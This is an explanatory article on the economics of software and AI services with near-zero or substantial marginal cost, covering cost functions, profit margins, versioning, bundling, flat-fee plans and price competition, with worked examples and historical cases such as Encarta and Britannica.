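# Near-zero marginal cost and profit in software and AI

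## Marginal cost, fixed cost and the different measures of profit

A software company may pay engineers for years before it has anything to sell, but it can then supply each additional customer for very little. Economists describe this by separating a firm's fixed cost, which stays the same however much the firm sells, from its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) models have a similar cost structure, with the large difference that every answer from a model uses computing power that somebody has to pay for.

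A company can keep nearly all of the price of each extra sale and still lose money. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, had revenue of $3.02 billion in the second half of 2025. The direct costs of supplying its customers were $496 million, or about 16 cents per dollar of revenue. Atlassian still made an operating loss of $144 million, because it spent another 88 cents per dollar of revenue on research, marketing and administration. Whether growth eliminates a loss like this depends on which of those costs rise with sales.

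### Fixed, sunk, marginal and average cost

The simplest cost function for a software firm is

C(q) = F + cq

where q is the number of units the firm sells, F is its fixed cost, c is its marginal cost and C(q) is its total cost. A unit can be a copy, a subscription or an answer from an AI model. Selling one more unit always adds c to the total. Average cost is the total divided by the number of units:

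C(q)/q = F/q + c

As q grows, F/q shrinks, so average cost falls towards c without reaching it. If F is $60 million and c is $5, average cost is $125 at half a million units, $35 at two million and $11 at ten million, while marginal cost stays at $5.

At a price p, each sale contributes p − c towards the fixed cost. Profit is therefore (p − c)q − F, and the firm breaks even when q = F/(p − c). A firm with the costs above that charges $100 earns $95 on every sale, but it loses $12.5 million if it sells only half a million units.

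A sunk cost is one that the firm cannot recover. Fixed and sunk costs overlap, but they are not the same. A software company that closes down can recover part of what it spent on servers by selling them, but not the wages it paid programmers to write a product that nobody bought. Before writing a program, a firm needs to expect enough revenue to cover both F and cq. Once F is sunk, selling at any price above c leaves the firm better off than not selling, even if the project as a whole loses money.

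The formula treats F as a single payment, which makes most real software companies look more profitable than they are. Programs need constant rewriting, and Atlassian's research and development expenses for those six months were $1.58 billion. A cost is fixed if it does not depend on the number of units sold, even if it recurs every year or grows.

### Why digital goods fit the pattern

The classic account of this cost structure is in *Information Rules*, a 1998 business strategy book by the economists Shapiro and Varian. They define information as anything that can be encoded as a stream of bits, and observe that it costs a lot to produce but little to reproduce. A book that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to produce costs a dollar or two to print and bind, and a $100 million film cost a few cents to copy onto videotape.

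*Information Rules* makes three further observations that correspond closely to the terms of the cost function. Most of the cost is sunk once the first copy exists, so F is large and unrecoverable. Further copies cost roughly the same amount each, so c is constant. The number of copies has no natural limit, so q can grow without the producer building another factory. This last property is unusual. Varian points out in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* that a constant fixed cost and zero marginal cost, which textbooks often assume, are rare for physical products because nearly every production process runs into a capacity limit. For information goods, he calls this cost structure "the baseline case". He extends the point to computer chips, since a plant can cost several billion dollars and one more chip only a few dollars. Unlike a downloadable program, however, a chip plant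 has a maximum output.

In *Digital Economics*, a review of research on digital markets, Goldfarb and Tucker (2019) argue that a marginal cost of zero changes fairly little by itself. Demand still falls as the price rises, and a firm with no marginal cost picks the price at which one more sale would add nothing to its revenue. Digital goods are distinctive because they are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The usual comparison is with a fire, which can light a second fire without getting any smaller.

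Because software is non-rival, anyone can make a perfect copy at almost no cost unless law or technology prevents it, and the copier never had to pay the fixed cost F. So a low marginal cost c does not guarantee a profit. The producer also needs some reason why buyers will pay well above c, such as copyright or the lack of a close substitute.

The marginal cost of software is usually small but still above zero. Much software now runs on servers the seller owns or rents, and each additional customer uses some storage and processing, may ask for support, and often pays by card, which incurs a fee. Some of these costs rise in steps. A server with spare capacity can take on another user for practically nothing, but once it is full the company has to rent a second one. Marginal cost per user therefore looks lower when calculated for one more user today than for a year's growth in users.

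Winning a customer can cost more than supplying the product. Atlassian spent $713 million on marketing and sales in the second half of 2025, compared with $496 million on supplying its customers. It would have spent some of the marketing and sales money anyway, for example on brand advertising, but a salesperson's commission on a new contract is a marginal cost, so the cost of copying the software understates the cost of an extra sale.

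### Tokens, training and serving

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Developers commonly quote prices per million tokens. Training produces the model, and the developer pays for it before selling anything. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer customers' requests. In the cost function, the cost of training belongs in F and the cost of serving in c.

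*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, treats training as a sunk cost of between $1 million and $400 million per model, so the marginal cost of a token depends mainly on chips, memory and energy. Buyers cannot store or resell tokens as they might a book or a transferable software license. Tokens also differ by model, with prices in the study ranging from $0.15 per million tokens for a small OpenAI model to $15 for one of Anthropic's larger Claude models, so "one more unit" has to be defined for a particular model.

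Goldfarb and Tucker's distinction helps show how AI differs from ordinary software. A trained model is as non-rival as any other file, but the chips that run it are rival, because capacity used for one customer's request is unavailable for another's. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which models when organizations replace workers with AI, uses the same split. It spreads a fixed training cost over the number of deployments and adds a running cost for each one. It counts integration, maintenance and human oversight as recurring costs along with inference, and rejects the idea that AI has a marginal cost of zero. So for a business that uses AI, the bill for tokens may be only part of c.

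### Gross, operating and incremental margin

Company accounts do not report F and c. They report margins, and each margin leaves something out.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying customers. It excludes the costs of research, sales and administration, as well as the cost of training if a model developer books it as research. Analysts often use gross margin as a stand-in for (p − c)/p, the share of the price left after marginal cost. The two can differ because direct costs can include items that barely change with sales in the short run, such as support staff salaries, and because gross margin usually excludes sales commissions, which do change with sales.

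Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including research, sales and administration. It leaves out interest, taxes, and gains or losses on financial instruments.

Incremental margin is the change in profit divided by the change in revenue, using operating profit here unless stated otherwise. It leaves out every cost that stayed the same. If p, c and F stay constant as sales grow, incremental margin equals (p − c)/p, whether the firm makes a profit or a loss. In practice, they rarely stay constant. Between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, Atlassian's revenue rose by $545 million and its gross profit by $490 million, but its operating loss widened by $55 million because spending on research and sales grew even faster. Its incremental margin was therefore about 90% on gross profit and −10% on operating profit.

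Half a year later, Atlassian was making an operating profit. *Quarterly revenue of $1,766 million, up 28% year-over-year*, its results release for the quarter to June 2026, reports operating income of $211 million, a 12% margin. Compared with the quarter to December 2025, revenue was up by about $180 million and the operating result by about $259 million, an incremental margin of 144%. When revenue rises, the incremental margin can exceed 100% only if total costs fall, and Atlassian's fell by about $79 million. Neither −10% nor 144% indicates what it costs Atlassian to serve one more customer.

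At AI companies, the measures of profit can differ much more. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion, a loss of $80 billion under standard US accounting rules, and an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, a margin of 10%. Most of the gap between the loss and the adjusted income came from convertible notes, which are debts that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. The adjusted figure also excludes the cost of the shares that Anthropic gives its employees as pay. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion and a net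 loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of the year.

Anthropic also reports its revenue per dollar of computing cost. Tully puts second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion and spending on compute (the chips, data centers and power that AI runs on) at $5.6 billion, a ratio of 2.08. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, which Anthropic attributed mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Sacra cautions against converting these ratios into gross margins of 52% and 42%, because the compute spending covers more than answering customers' requests. Excluding the other computing work would raise the margin, and adding direct costs other than compute, such as payment fees, would lower it.

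A net loss is even less informative about c. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion. Those figures could equally result from a healthy contribution on every answer and a huge fixed cost, or from a loss on every answer. More sales would shrink the total loss in the first case and deepen it in the second.

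### Two firms with the same fixed cost

To see how much profit depends on c, suppose a software firm and an AI service each have a fixed cost of $60 million and charge $100 per unit. The software firm's marginal cost is $5 and the AI service's is $45. Assume also that c covers all direct costs and F covers everything else, so that gross margin equals incremental margin.

| | Software firm (c = $5) | AI service (c = $45) |
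|---|---|---|
| **Price of $100** | | |
| Contribution per unit | $95 | $55 |
| Break-even sales | 0.63 million | 1.09 million |
| Profit at 2 million units | $130 million | $50 million |
| Operating margin at 2 million units | 65% | 25% |
| Incremental margin | 95% | 55% |
| **Price of $50** | | |
| Contribution per unit | $45 | $5 |
| Break-even sales | 1.33 million | 12 million |
| Profit at 2 million units | $30 million | −$50 million |
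| Operating margin at 2 million units | 30% | −50% |
| Incremental margin | 90% | 10% |

At a price of $100 and sales of two million units, both firms are good businesses. The AI service needs about 70% more sales than the software firm to break even, and beyond that point it keeps 55 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, compared with 95 cents for the software firm.

If the price is halved to $50, the software firm loses about half of its contribution per unit and needs roughly twice the sales to break even. The AI service loses ten elevenths of its contribution per unit and needs eleven times the sales. A lower price would normally attract more buyers, but the AI service would have to sell 22 million units to return to its old profit of $50 million, while the software firm would need to sell 4.2 million to return to $130 million. If the $60 million is already sunk, the AI service should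 still keep selling at $50, because two million sales would recover $10 million of it.

AI firms can hope that their costs fall along with their prices. Suppose the AI service's marginal cost also halves, to $22.50. Its incremental margin returns to 55%, the same as before the price cut. But its contribution per unit is now only $27.50 and its fixed cost is unchanged, so break-even sales double to 2.18 million units. Although its gross margin is the same as before the price cut, at two million units the firm now loses $5 million instead of making $50 million.

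## How software firms price products that cost almost nothing to copy

The software firm and the AI service in the example above both took their price as given. A firm without close competitors sets its own price, and when its marginal cost is near zero, that cost is of very little use in deciding what to charge.

### Pricing by value

Many firms set prices by adding a percentage to cost. If a software firm with a marginal cost of $5 adds 50%, it charges $7.50 and needs 24 million sales to recover a fixed cost of $60 million. Adding the percentage to average cost instead is circular, because average cost depends on sales and sales depend on the price. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) therefore recommends pricing information by its value to the buyer.

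Suppose each potential customer wants one copy, and that the most they would pay (their valuation) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and V dollars. At a price p, a share 1 − p/V of them will buy. Profit per potential customer, before fixed cost, is

(p − c)(1 − p/V)

which is highest when p = (V + c)/2. If V is $200, the best price is $100 with no marginal cost and $102.50 with a marginal cost of $5. Raising V to $300 would add $50 to the price. The fixed cost does not appear in the formula, so the best price is the same whatever the program cost to write.

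At a price of $100 and no marginal cost, half the potential customers buy, so the seller earns $50 per potential customer. The average valuation is $100, so the seller fails to collect the other $50. Of that, $25 stays with buyers who would have paid more, and $25 is lost because people who value the program at less than $100 go without it, even though supplying them would cost nothing. Sellers use versions, site licenses and bundles to try to collect part of this $50.

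### Versions and free tiers

A seller that knew the most each customer would pay would charge that amount. Sometimes the seller can estimate it well enough from a visible characteristic, as with student discounts. Otherwise the seller can offer several versions at different prices and let customers choose, which economists call versioning. But the customers who would pay the most can also buy the cheap version.

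Varian's model shows how sellers can price software that costs almost nothing to copy. For example, a program with no marginal cost might have 100 potential professional customers and 100 potential student customers. The full version is worth $500 to each professional and $120 to each student. If the seller offers only the full version, it earns the most by charging $500 and selling only to professionals. In the table, the seller also offers a cheaper version with some features removed.

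| Cheap version | Worth to a student | Worth to a professional | Price of cheap version | Highest price of full version | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | $500 | $50,000 |
| Slightly limited | $100 | $150 | $100 | $450 | $55,000 |
| Severely limited | $80 | $90 | $80 | $490 | $57,000 |

A professional who buys the slightly limited version at $100 comes out $50 ahead, so the full version has to leave the professional at least $50 ahead too, which caps its price at $450. Making the cheap version worse costs the seller $20 per student but lets it charge each professional $40 more. In Varian's model, the seller keeps reducing quality until the revenue it loses from students equals the revenue it gains from professionals.

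Some software firms sell a limited version of a product at a lower price. The student version of Mathematica, a program for mathematical calculation, once sold for a little over $100, while the professional version sold for over $500. The student version switched off the computer's floating-point co-processor, which made calculations much slower. Microsoft sold Windows NT Workstation 4.0 for about $260 and limited it to ten simultaneous connections when used as a web server. The server edition cost $730 or more, though an analysis cited by Varian found that it was essentially the same program. In both cases, the expensive version cost about as much to copy as the cheap one.

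In the example, students would get nothing without the deliberately slowed version, so versioning makes the seller better off and the students no worse off. If the seller would otherwise have served both groups at a single low price, versioning can reduce the total benefit.

Versioning also fails to raise profit in some markets, because the cheaper version takes customers away from the expensive one. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* concludes that a monopolist should add a lower-quality version if that version, sold alone at its most profitable price, would reach a larger share of the market than the high-quality version sold alone. The example meets this condition because the slightly limited version alone would reach everyone and the full version alone only half. But if valuations were spread evenly and everyone valued the limited version at 60% of the full one, either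 version alone would sell to the same half of the market, and offering both would earn nothing extra. For versioning to raise profit, the removed features have to make up a larger share of the full version's value for customers with high valuations than for those with low ones.

A free tier is a version with a price of zero. Customers pay when they reach its limits, such as a cap on storage or on the number of collaborators, and those who do tend to be the heaviest users. Free versions also let customers judge a program's quality, which is hard to do before using it. *Experience Information Goods* models a seller that uses a low-quality version for this purpose. In the model, as upgrades become more profitable, the seller cuts that version's quality to the lowest level that still reveals how good the full product is.

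Free users still cost something to serve. If a share s of all users pays a price p, revenue per user is sp, and the service covers its running costs only if sp is at least c, the cost of serving one user. When 4% of users pay $100 a year, annual revenue is $4 per user. A service that costs $1 per user to run each year makes $3 per user, and one that costs $5 loses $1 per user.

The best evidence on free software concerns trials that expire. *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani, 2020) uses an experiment in which a leading software company randomly gave 337,724 new users a free trial of 7, 14 or 30 days. Giving everyone 7 days instead of the usual 30 raised subscriptions by 5.59%, while 14 days made no significant difference. The users for whom a short trial worked best were more often beginners and students, some of whom may have needed the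 software for only a few days. Choosing a trial length for each user raised the gain to 6.81%, so most of the benefit came from shortening the trial for everyone. A permanent free tier has no deadline, so only its other limits can push users to subscribe.

### Seats and site licenses

Business software firms often charge per seat, with a monthly or yearly fee for each named user. Larger organizations pay more in total, and the seller doesn't need to guess how much each one values the software, because headcount is visible and usually rises with that value. Organizations could save money by sharing accounts, but contracts commonly forbid this, and people who share a login lose their separate settings and permissions.

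Per-seat pricing still excludes occasional users. If a company has 1,000 employees and the software's value per employee is spread evenly from $0 to $100 a year, the company will buy 500 seats at $50 a year each, for a total of $25,000. The other 500 employees go without, although the seller could supply them for almost nothing.

Under a site license, the company pays one price for everyone. The software is worth $50,000 to the company, but the seller cannot charge that much while it also sells seats. By buying 500 seats, the company would get $37,500 of value for $25,000, a gain of $12,500. It will therefore pay at most $50,000 minus $12,500, or $37,500, for a site license, which is 50% more than it would spend on seats. To get closer to $50,000, the seller can raise the seat price or stop selling seats to large customers.

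A site license works because the seller only has to estimate the total value to the company, which is easier than estimating the value to each employee. *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) describes site licenses, subscriptions and bundles as three forms of the same strategy. A site license combines the valuations of different people, a subscription combines one person's valuations at different times, and a bundle combines valuations of different products.

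### The bundling theorem

Bakos and Brynjolfsson, in *Bundling Information Goods*, calculated how much a seller can earn by bundling many products. With only one product, zero marginal cost, and valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, revenue per potential buyer at price p is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the price is 0.5. The average valuation is 0.5, so the seller collects half of the available value.

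Suppose a seller bundles n such products, and valuations are independent, meaning that how much a person values one product doesn't predict how much they value another. Each person will value some products highly and others little, and these differences tend to cancel out. The standard deviation of a person's average valuation is 0.29/√n, or about 0.03 for 100 products, so nearly everyone values the 100-product bundle at between 0.44 and 0.56 per product. If the seller charges 0.44 per product, about 98% of people buy the bundle.

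At the most profitable price, a bundle of two products earns 0.27 per product, a bundle of 20 earns 0.38 and a bundle of 100 earns 0.43. As the bundle grows, revenue per product approaches 0.5, the full value of each product. In that limit, everyone buys the bundle but keeps almost none of its value, because the price is close to what the bundle is worth to each buyer.

The theorem holds even when valuations are not evenly spread, and each product can have its own distribution. It assumes a single seller, customers who want at most one of each product and cannot resell it, and valuations that are independent, bounded and never negative. It also assumes that adding a product never makes the bundle less valuable.

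The result also depends on the bundle being large, and a small bundle can earn the seller less than separate sales would. If 90% of people value each of two products at $10 and the rest at $1, the seller earns $9 per potential buyer on each product by charging $10 separately. At $20 for the pair, only the 81% of people who value both products at $10 buy, and earnings fall to $8.10 per product. Because customers have limited time and money, the value of each additional product also eventually falls towards zero. A person with one free evening a week, for example, will not pay ten times as much for ten times as many films.

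Marginal cost changes the result. If each product costs c to supply, a very large bundle earns close to 0.5 − c per product. The best separate price is (1 + c)/2, which earns (1 − c)²/4. The two are equal when

0.5 − c = (1 − c)²/4

which simplifies to c² + 2c − 1 = 0, so c = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that cost the large bundle earns more, and above it separate sales do. For a bundle of only two products the threshold is about 0.14.

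Marginal costs can make bundling unprofitable because the seller has to supply every buyer with every product, including those the buyer values at less than they cost to supply. With separate prices, people skip those products and the seller saves the cost. The problem is worse when most people have no use for most of the products. In an example from Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 99% of people value each product at zero, and the other 1% have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. A marginal cost of 0.0041 would make bundling these products unprofitable. This helps to explain why sellers bundle thousands of articles in an online library but rarely bundle thousands of physical goods.

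Correlated valuations can weaken the result even at zero cost. In the extreme case, each person values every product in the bundle equally, so high valuations of some products don't offset low valuations of others, and a bundle earns 0.25 per product, the same as separate sales. The theorem still holds if correlations are weaker and fade between more distant products, as they might between stock prices in different industries, but the seller needs a larger bundle.

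A common factor that affects valuations of every product, such as whether the customer is a business or a household, makes bundling even less profitable. Suppose half of the customers are businesses that value each product at 0.5 on average, and half are households that value each at 0.2. A large bundle at a single price earns at most about 0.25 per product, by selling only to the businesses. If the seller can tell the groups apart, it can charge each its own average and earn about 0.35. The antivirus company Network Associates did something similar by charging home and business users different prices for identical bundles.

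### Tests with songs and office software

Shiller and Waldfogel (2008), in *Music for a Song*, asked 465 students for the most they would pay for each of 50 popular songs. Treating marginal cost as zero, they calculated that a seller charging the same price for every song would earn the most at $1.87 a song, collecting 29.4% of the songs' total value to the students. A bundle of all 50 would earn the most at $36.08. At that price, 247 students would buy it and the seller would collect 32.1% of the total value, earning 9.2% more than at the single price.

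If valuations were independent and spread evenly from zero, a bundle of 50 would raise revenue by well over half. But song valuations had an average correlation of 0.44, because some students were willing to pay more for music in general. Differences between students accounted for 39.5% of the variation in valuations, and differences between songs for only 4.4%. The gains leveled off as bundles grew. On average, bundles of two songs earned about the same as single songs, bundles of ten earned 6.3% more, and bundles of 25 earned 8.2% more. In a later version of the study, with nearly 1,000 students and 100 songs, Shiller and Waldfogel (2009) found that bundles and other alternatives to a single price could raise revenue by between a sixth and a third. No scheme that offered everyone the same terms collected more than 40% of the songs' value to students.

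Survey answers may differ from what people actually pay. In *An Empirical Analysis of Digital Music Bundling Strategies*, Danaher, Huang and colleagues (2014) used real sales from a major record label. In 2009 the label raised the price of its 2,000 best-selling songs from $0.99 to $1.29 in stages. From the changes in song and album sales, they estimated how buyers choose between the two, then simulated other prices. Charging between $0.89 and $1.29 a song, depending on popularity, and cutting the album from $9.99 to $7 would raise revenue by 18%. Selling only the album would reduce revenue by 20% at $9.99 and by 3% at $6. An album is a small bundle in which one or two songs account for most of the demand, so it is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The label would earn more from mixed bundling, which means selling the album alongside the individual songs.

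The office suite is the classic software bundle. Microsoft sold the word processor Word and the spreadsheet Excel for $495 each, and most customers did not buy both, according to Hardcore Software's *032. Winning With the Suite*, an insider's history of the company. Gandal, Markovich and Riordan (2018), in *Ain't it "suite"?*, estimated demand for word processors, spreadsheets and suites from sales between 1992 and 1998, then simulated the market with and without Microsoft's suite. They estimated a correlation of 0.46 between people's valuations of the two programs. At that correlation, selling the suite alongside the separate programs raised Microsoft's simulated profit by 74% if it was a monopolist and 79% if it had competitors. With a correlation of −0.46, the gains were 47% and 48%.

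In this case, positive correlation made bundling more profitable, probably because only about a quarter of potential customers bought anything and the profit on each copy was small. Gandal and colleagues estimated that each copy of Office cost Microsoft $226, including discs, manuals and telephone support, and the simulated price was only about $20 higher. When the typical person will not buy at a profitable price, the seller depends on people who value the programs unusually highly, and positive correlation means that more people value both highly. However, the study has only 62 observations, and many of its estimates, including the effect of price on demand, are not statistically significant. It is reasonable evidence that correlation does not always hurt bundling, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

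Such studies also don't show that software companies choose their versions and bundles well. In *Evaluating Pricing Strategy Using e-Commerce Data*, Ghose and Sundararajan (2006) randomly sampled 330 software products on Amazon and found 51 titles sold in two or more versions and 68 sold in bundles. They knew of no published evidence at the time that companies made these choices optimally.

### Unlimited-use plans

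A flat monthly fee for unlimited use bundles everything the customer might do with the product that month. Since one more use costs the customer nothing, they will use the product whenever doing so is worth anything to them, even if it is worth less than it costs the seller.

The theorem's numbers also apply if each customer has many possible uses, with independent valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each use costs the seller c, charging per use earns (1 − c)²/4 per possible use, and an unlimited plan earns about 0.5 − c. The seller can also combine the two by charging c for each use and a fixed fee for access. Customers then skip the uses they value at less than c, and the fee can collect nearly all of the remaining value, which is (1 − c)²/2 per possible use.

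| Marginal cost per use | Charge per use | Unlimited plan | Access fee plus c per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.13 |

The unlimited plan earns c²/2 less than an access fee with a charge per use, where c is the seller's cost per use. When c is 0.1, the difference is about 1% of profit, and a seller might accept that loss to avoid metering and billing every use. When c is 0.3, the difference is 18%. The songs in Shiller and Waldfogel's first study had no marginal cost, and the best combination of fee and per-song price they found was $35.55 plus one cent per song, which is practically an unlimited plan.

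The table assumes that all customers use the product equally. In practice, a few may use it far more than the rest. This hardly matters for ordinary software, but it does for AI subscriptions, where each request uses computing power. Suppose 1,000 subscribers pay $20 a month, and 900 of them make 100 requests each while the other 100 make 3,000 each. At a tenth of a cent per request, serving them all costs $390 out of $20,000 in revenue. At six cents per request, it costs $23,400, so the seller loses $3,400 a month. At that higher rate, the seller earns $14 on each light user and loses $160 on each heavy user.

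Raising the price may not help, because light users are the most likely to leave. If the seller charges $25 and 300 of them cancel, revenue falls to $17,500 but costs fall only to $21,600, so the loss grows to $4,100. Limiting use, or charging for requests above a monthly allowance, would reduce the cost of heavy users without driving away light ones.

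## When price competition removes the profit

Versions, bundles and flat fees raise profit only while customers cannot get nearly the same product elsewhere. When they can, sellers may undercut each other. In the simplest case, firms sell identical products, each sets its own price, and every customer buys from the cheapest. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, the French mathematician who described it in 1883.

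### How undercutting works

Suppose two software firms have each spent $60 million writing equivalent programs, and each copy costs $5 to supply. There are 4 million potential customers, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $200. If both firms charge $100, customers buy 2 million copies, half from each firm, and each firm makes a profit of $35 million. If one firm cuts its price to $99, it gets all the customers and its profit rises to about $130 million. Its rival sells nothing, and can do better by charging $98. The table shows how much each firm earns from sales, before subtracting the $60 million.

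| Price | Each firm's earnings if both charge this price | Earnings of a firm that charges $1 less than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $95 million | $190 million |
| $43 | $60 million | $117 million |
| $10 | $9.5 million | $15 million |
| $5 | $0 | −$4 million |

No price above $5 can last, because either firm would gain by charging slightly less. Below about $43, a firm with half the market cannot recover its $60 million fixed cost, but it still earns more by undercutting its rival than by matching it. The cuts stop at $5, where both firms lose their entire fixed cost. If copies cost nothing to supply, the same process ends at a price of zero. The total value buyers get beyond what they pay rises from $100 million at a price of $100 to $380 million at $5.

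A firm with a lower marginal cost than its rival can charge just under the rival's cost and take the whole market. It keeps roughly the difference between the two costs on each sale, unless the rival's cost is so high that the firm would prefer to charge less. For example, if the marginal costs are $5 and $8, the lower-cost firm sells about 3.8 million copies at just under $8 and earns about $11.5 million, far less than the $60 million it spent.

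A cost advantage is worth little when both firms' marginal costs are near zero, because the gap cannot be larger than the rival's cost. It can be worth much more when marginal costs are substantial, as they are for AI. If the two firms were AI services with marginal costs of $22.50 and $45, the one with the lower cost would earn about $70 million at a price just under $45, enough to cover a fixed cost of $60 million.

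### Why firms end up in price wars

If both firms had foreseen a price of $5, at least one of them would not have spent $60 million writing its program. But a firm may write its program before it knows that a rival is writing one too. Once both programs exist, the $60 million each firm spent is sunk, so it doesn't affect whether another price cut would increase the firm's profit.

Each firm may also hope to outlast the other. Suppose customers pay every year and each firm spends $20 million a year updating its program. At a price of $5, each firm loses that $20 million every year. If one gives up, the other can charge about $100 and make about $170 million a year. Staying for another year is therefore worthwhile if the rival has more than about a 12% chance of leaving, even if the survivor would have the market to itself for only one year. Since both firms can make this calculation, both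 may stay and keep losing money.

Growth gives firms another reason to stay in the market. Varian notes that firms compete intensely to become the largest when the largest firm has the lowest costs. He adds that the leader can change very quickly in a market growing by 40% a year. WordStar and WordPerfect, for example, each once dominated word processing.

### Telephone directories, encyclopedias and browsers

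Telephone directories on CD-ROM came close to the textbook case of price competition. In 1986 Nynex charged $10,000 for a disc of its New York directory, according to *Pricing Information* (1998), lecture slides accompanying Shapiro and Varian's book. Two other companies, ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance, then compiled national directories. ProCD's database cost more than $10 million to compile, even though the workers in China who copied the listings earned only $3.50 a day. *Selective Marketing Made Easy* (Kane, 1994) reported that by October 1994 Digital Directory Assistance offered 91 million listings on five CDs. A correct phone number is the same on every disc, so customers had little reason to pay more for one directory than another. Both companies started at about $200, and competition then forced the price down to marginal cost, though the slides do not give a final price.

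Encyclopedias differ more from each other, but their prices also collapsed. In 1990, Encyclopaedia Britannica's sales reached a record $650 million, and its 32 printed volumes cost $1,500 to $2,000. In 1993, Microsoft released Encarta, an encyclopedia on CD-ROM. Silicon UK's *Tales In Tech History* gives its first price as $395, and TechSpot reports that its main rivals had charged the same. Two of those rivals, Compton's and Grolier, quickly cut their prices, and Microsoft responded by cutting Encarta's to $99. *Britannica and Encarta* (Backus and Cabral, 2001) instead gives an initial list price of $49.95, a figure that also appears in *Information Rules*.

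Britannica charged $995 for its CD-ROM in 1994, $200 in 1995, $150 in 1997 and $85 in 1998, according to the timeline in *Encyclopædia Britannica (C)* (Govindarajan and Kopallé, 2002). By 1996 the company's sales had fallen to about half their peak. In October 1999 it put the full text online for free, hoping to make money from advertising. Encarta also went online for free late that year.

Greenstein (2017), in *The Reference Wars*, argues that Britannica's managers understood the new technology and were able to use it, but that conflicts between the old business and the new one held them back. The company turned down an early approach from Microsoft because it feared that a CD-ROM would reduce sales of the printed books, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Britannica Gives In and Gets Online*, 1999). But refusing could protect those sales only until someone else published a good enough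 substitute.

The price of the discs never fell all the way to the cost of making them. In January 2001, Encarta's CD-ROM cost about $45 and Britannica's about $70 (Colker, 2001, *Net Encyclopedias Better Entry Point Than CD-ROMs*). Encarta had better multimedia and Britannica had more depth, so they were not perfect substitutes. For dozens of test topics, Colker found the same text in Encarta's free online version as on the disc, which suggests that some buyers were paying for convenience or did not know about the free version. An Encarta executive said that disc sales were still rising.

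Microsoft could afford low prices partly because it made money on other products. It arranged for computer makers to install Encarta on millions of new PCs at little or no charge, and each PC sold meant another sale of Windows. If a product has marginal cost c and each user brings its seller b dollars of profit from other products, the seller gains from any price above c − b, which can be negative. In a price war, the seller has the same advantage as a firm whose marginal cost is c − b.

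The same thing happened with web browsers. Netscape earned a significant part of its revenue from licenses for its browser, Navigator. Microsoft released Internet Explorer in July 1995, gave it away, and promised to always keep it free. Varian interprets this promise as a way to reassure users that they would not be charged once they depended on the browser. Microsoft spent about $100 million a year developing it, mainly to protect Windows, because software written for Navigator might have made people's choice of operating system matter less. Microsoft even paid the internet provider AOL for each subscriber AOL moved to Internet Explorer. Netscape made Navigator free in January 1998.

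### Product differences

Bertrand's result requires identical products. Suppose instead that customers' tastes range evenly from a strong preference for one program to an equally strong preference for the other, and that everyone buys one of the two. If the most loyal customers would pay up to t dollars extra for their preferred program, each firm's most profitable price is

p = c + t

A firm that charges less than this gains some customers from its rival, but loses more on the customers it already had. With a marginal cost of $5 and t equal to $40, both firms charge $45. If there are 4 million customers, each firm earns $80 million and more than covers its $60 million. If t is only $20, each earns $40 million, which is too little to cover the $60 million. The firms break even when t is $30.

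Firms can therefore protect their profit by making their products harder to substitute. *Pricing Information* gives the example of BigBook, a business directory that added maps to its listings. According to the slides, markets for information goods can sustain only a dominant firm with the lowest cost, firms that sell differentiated products, or a mix of the two.

### Limited capacity

A firm gains nothing by undercutting a rival if it cannot serve more customers. In a 1983 model by the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman, two firms first choose how much capacity to build and then compete on price. Kreps and Scheinkman showed that prices can stay well above marginal cost even if the products are identical, because the firms limit their capacity in advance.

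Suppose each of the two software firms could serve at most 1.3 million customers. At a price of $70, 2.6 million people want the program and both firms sell all they can. A firm that cut its price would attract customers it could not serve, and a firm that raised its price would lose more revenue than it gained. Each firm earns $84.5 million, enough to cover its $60 million cost. If capacity cost nothing extra, each firm would choose to build enough to serve 1.3 million customers. The result depends on assumptions, including which customers the cheaper firm serves when it cannot serve them all.

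Downloadable software has almost no capacity limit, so its prices usually lack this protection. AI services do have a capacity limit, but it protects their prices only while chips are scarce. A firm with idle chips has much the same reason to cut prices as a software firm does.

### Search and switching effort

Prices can rise a lot if comparing them takes customers even a little effort. Suppose both firms charge $5 and checking the other firm's price takes a customer $2 worth of effort. A firm can then charge $6 without losing customers who have already come to it. The other firm can do the same, and then both can raise their prices again. Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that this process can raise the price to what a single seller would charge, $102.50 in this example.

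That result is fragile. In Adam's *Competitive Prices in Markets with Search and Information Frictions*, buyers can see how prices differ between groups of sellers before deciding where to look. Prices then return to the competitive level, even though searching within each group still takes effort. In Varian's model, some customers compare prices and others do not. Sellers vary their prices unpredictably so that they sometimes win the customers who compare but still charge the others a high price on average. Studies of online shops have found frequent small price changes that fit this pattern.

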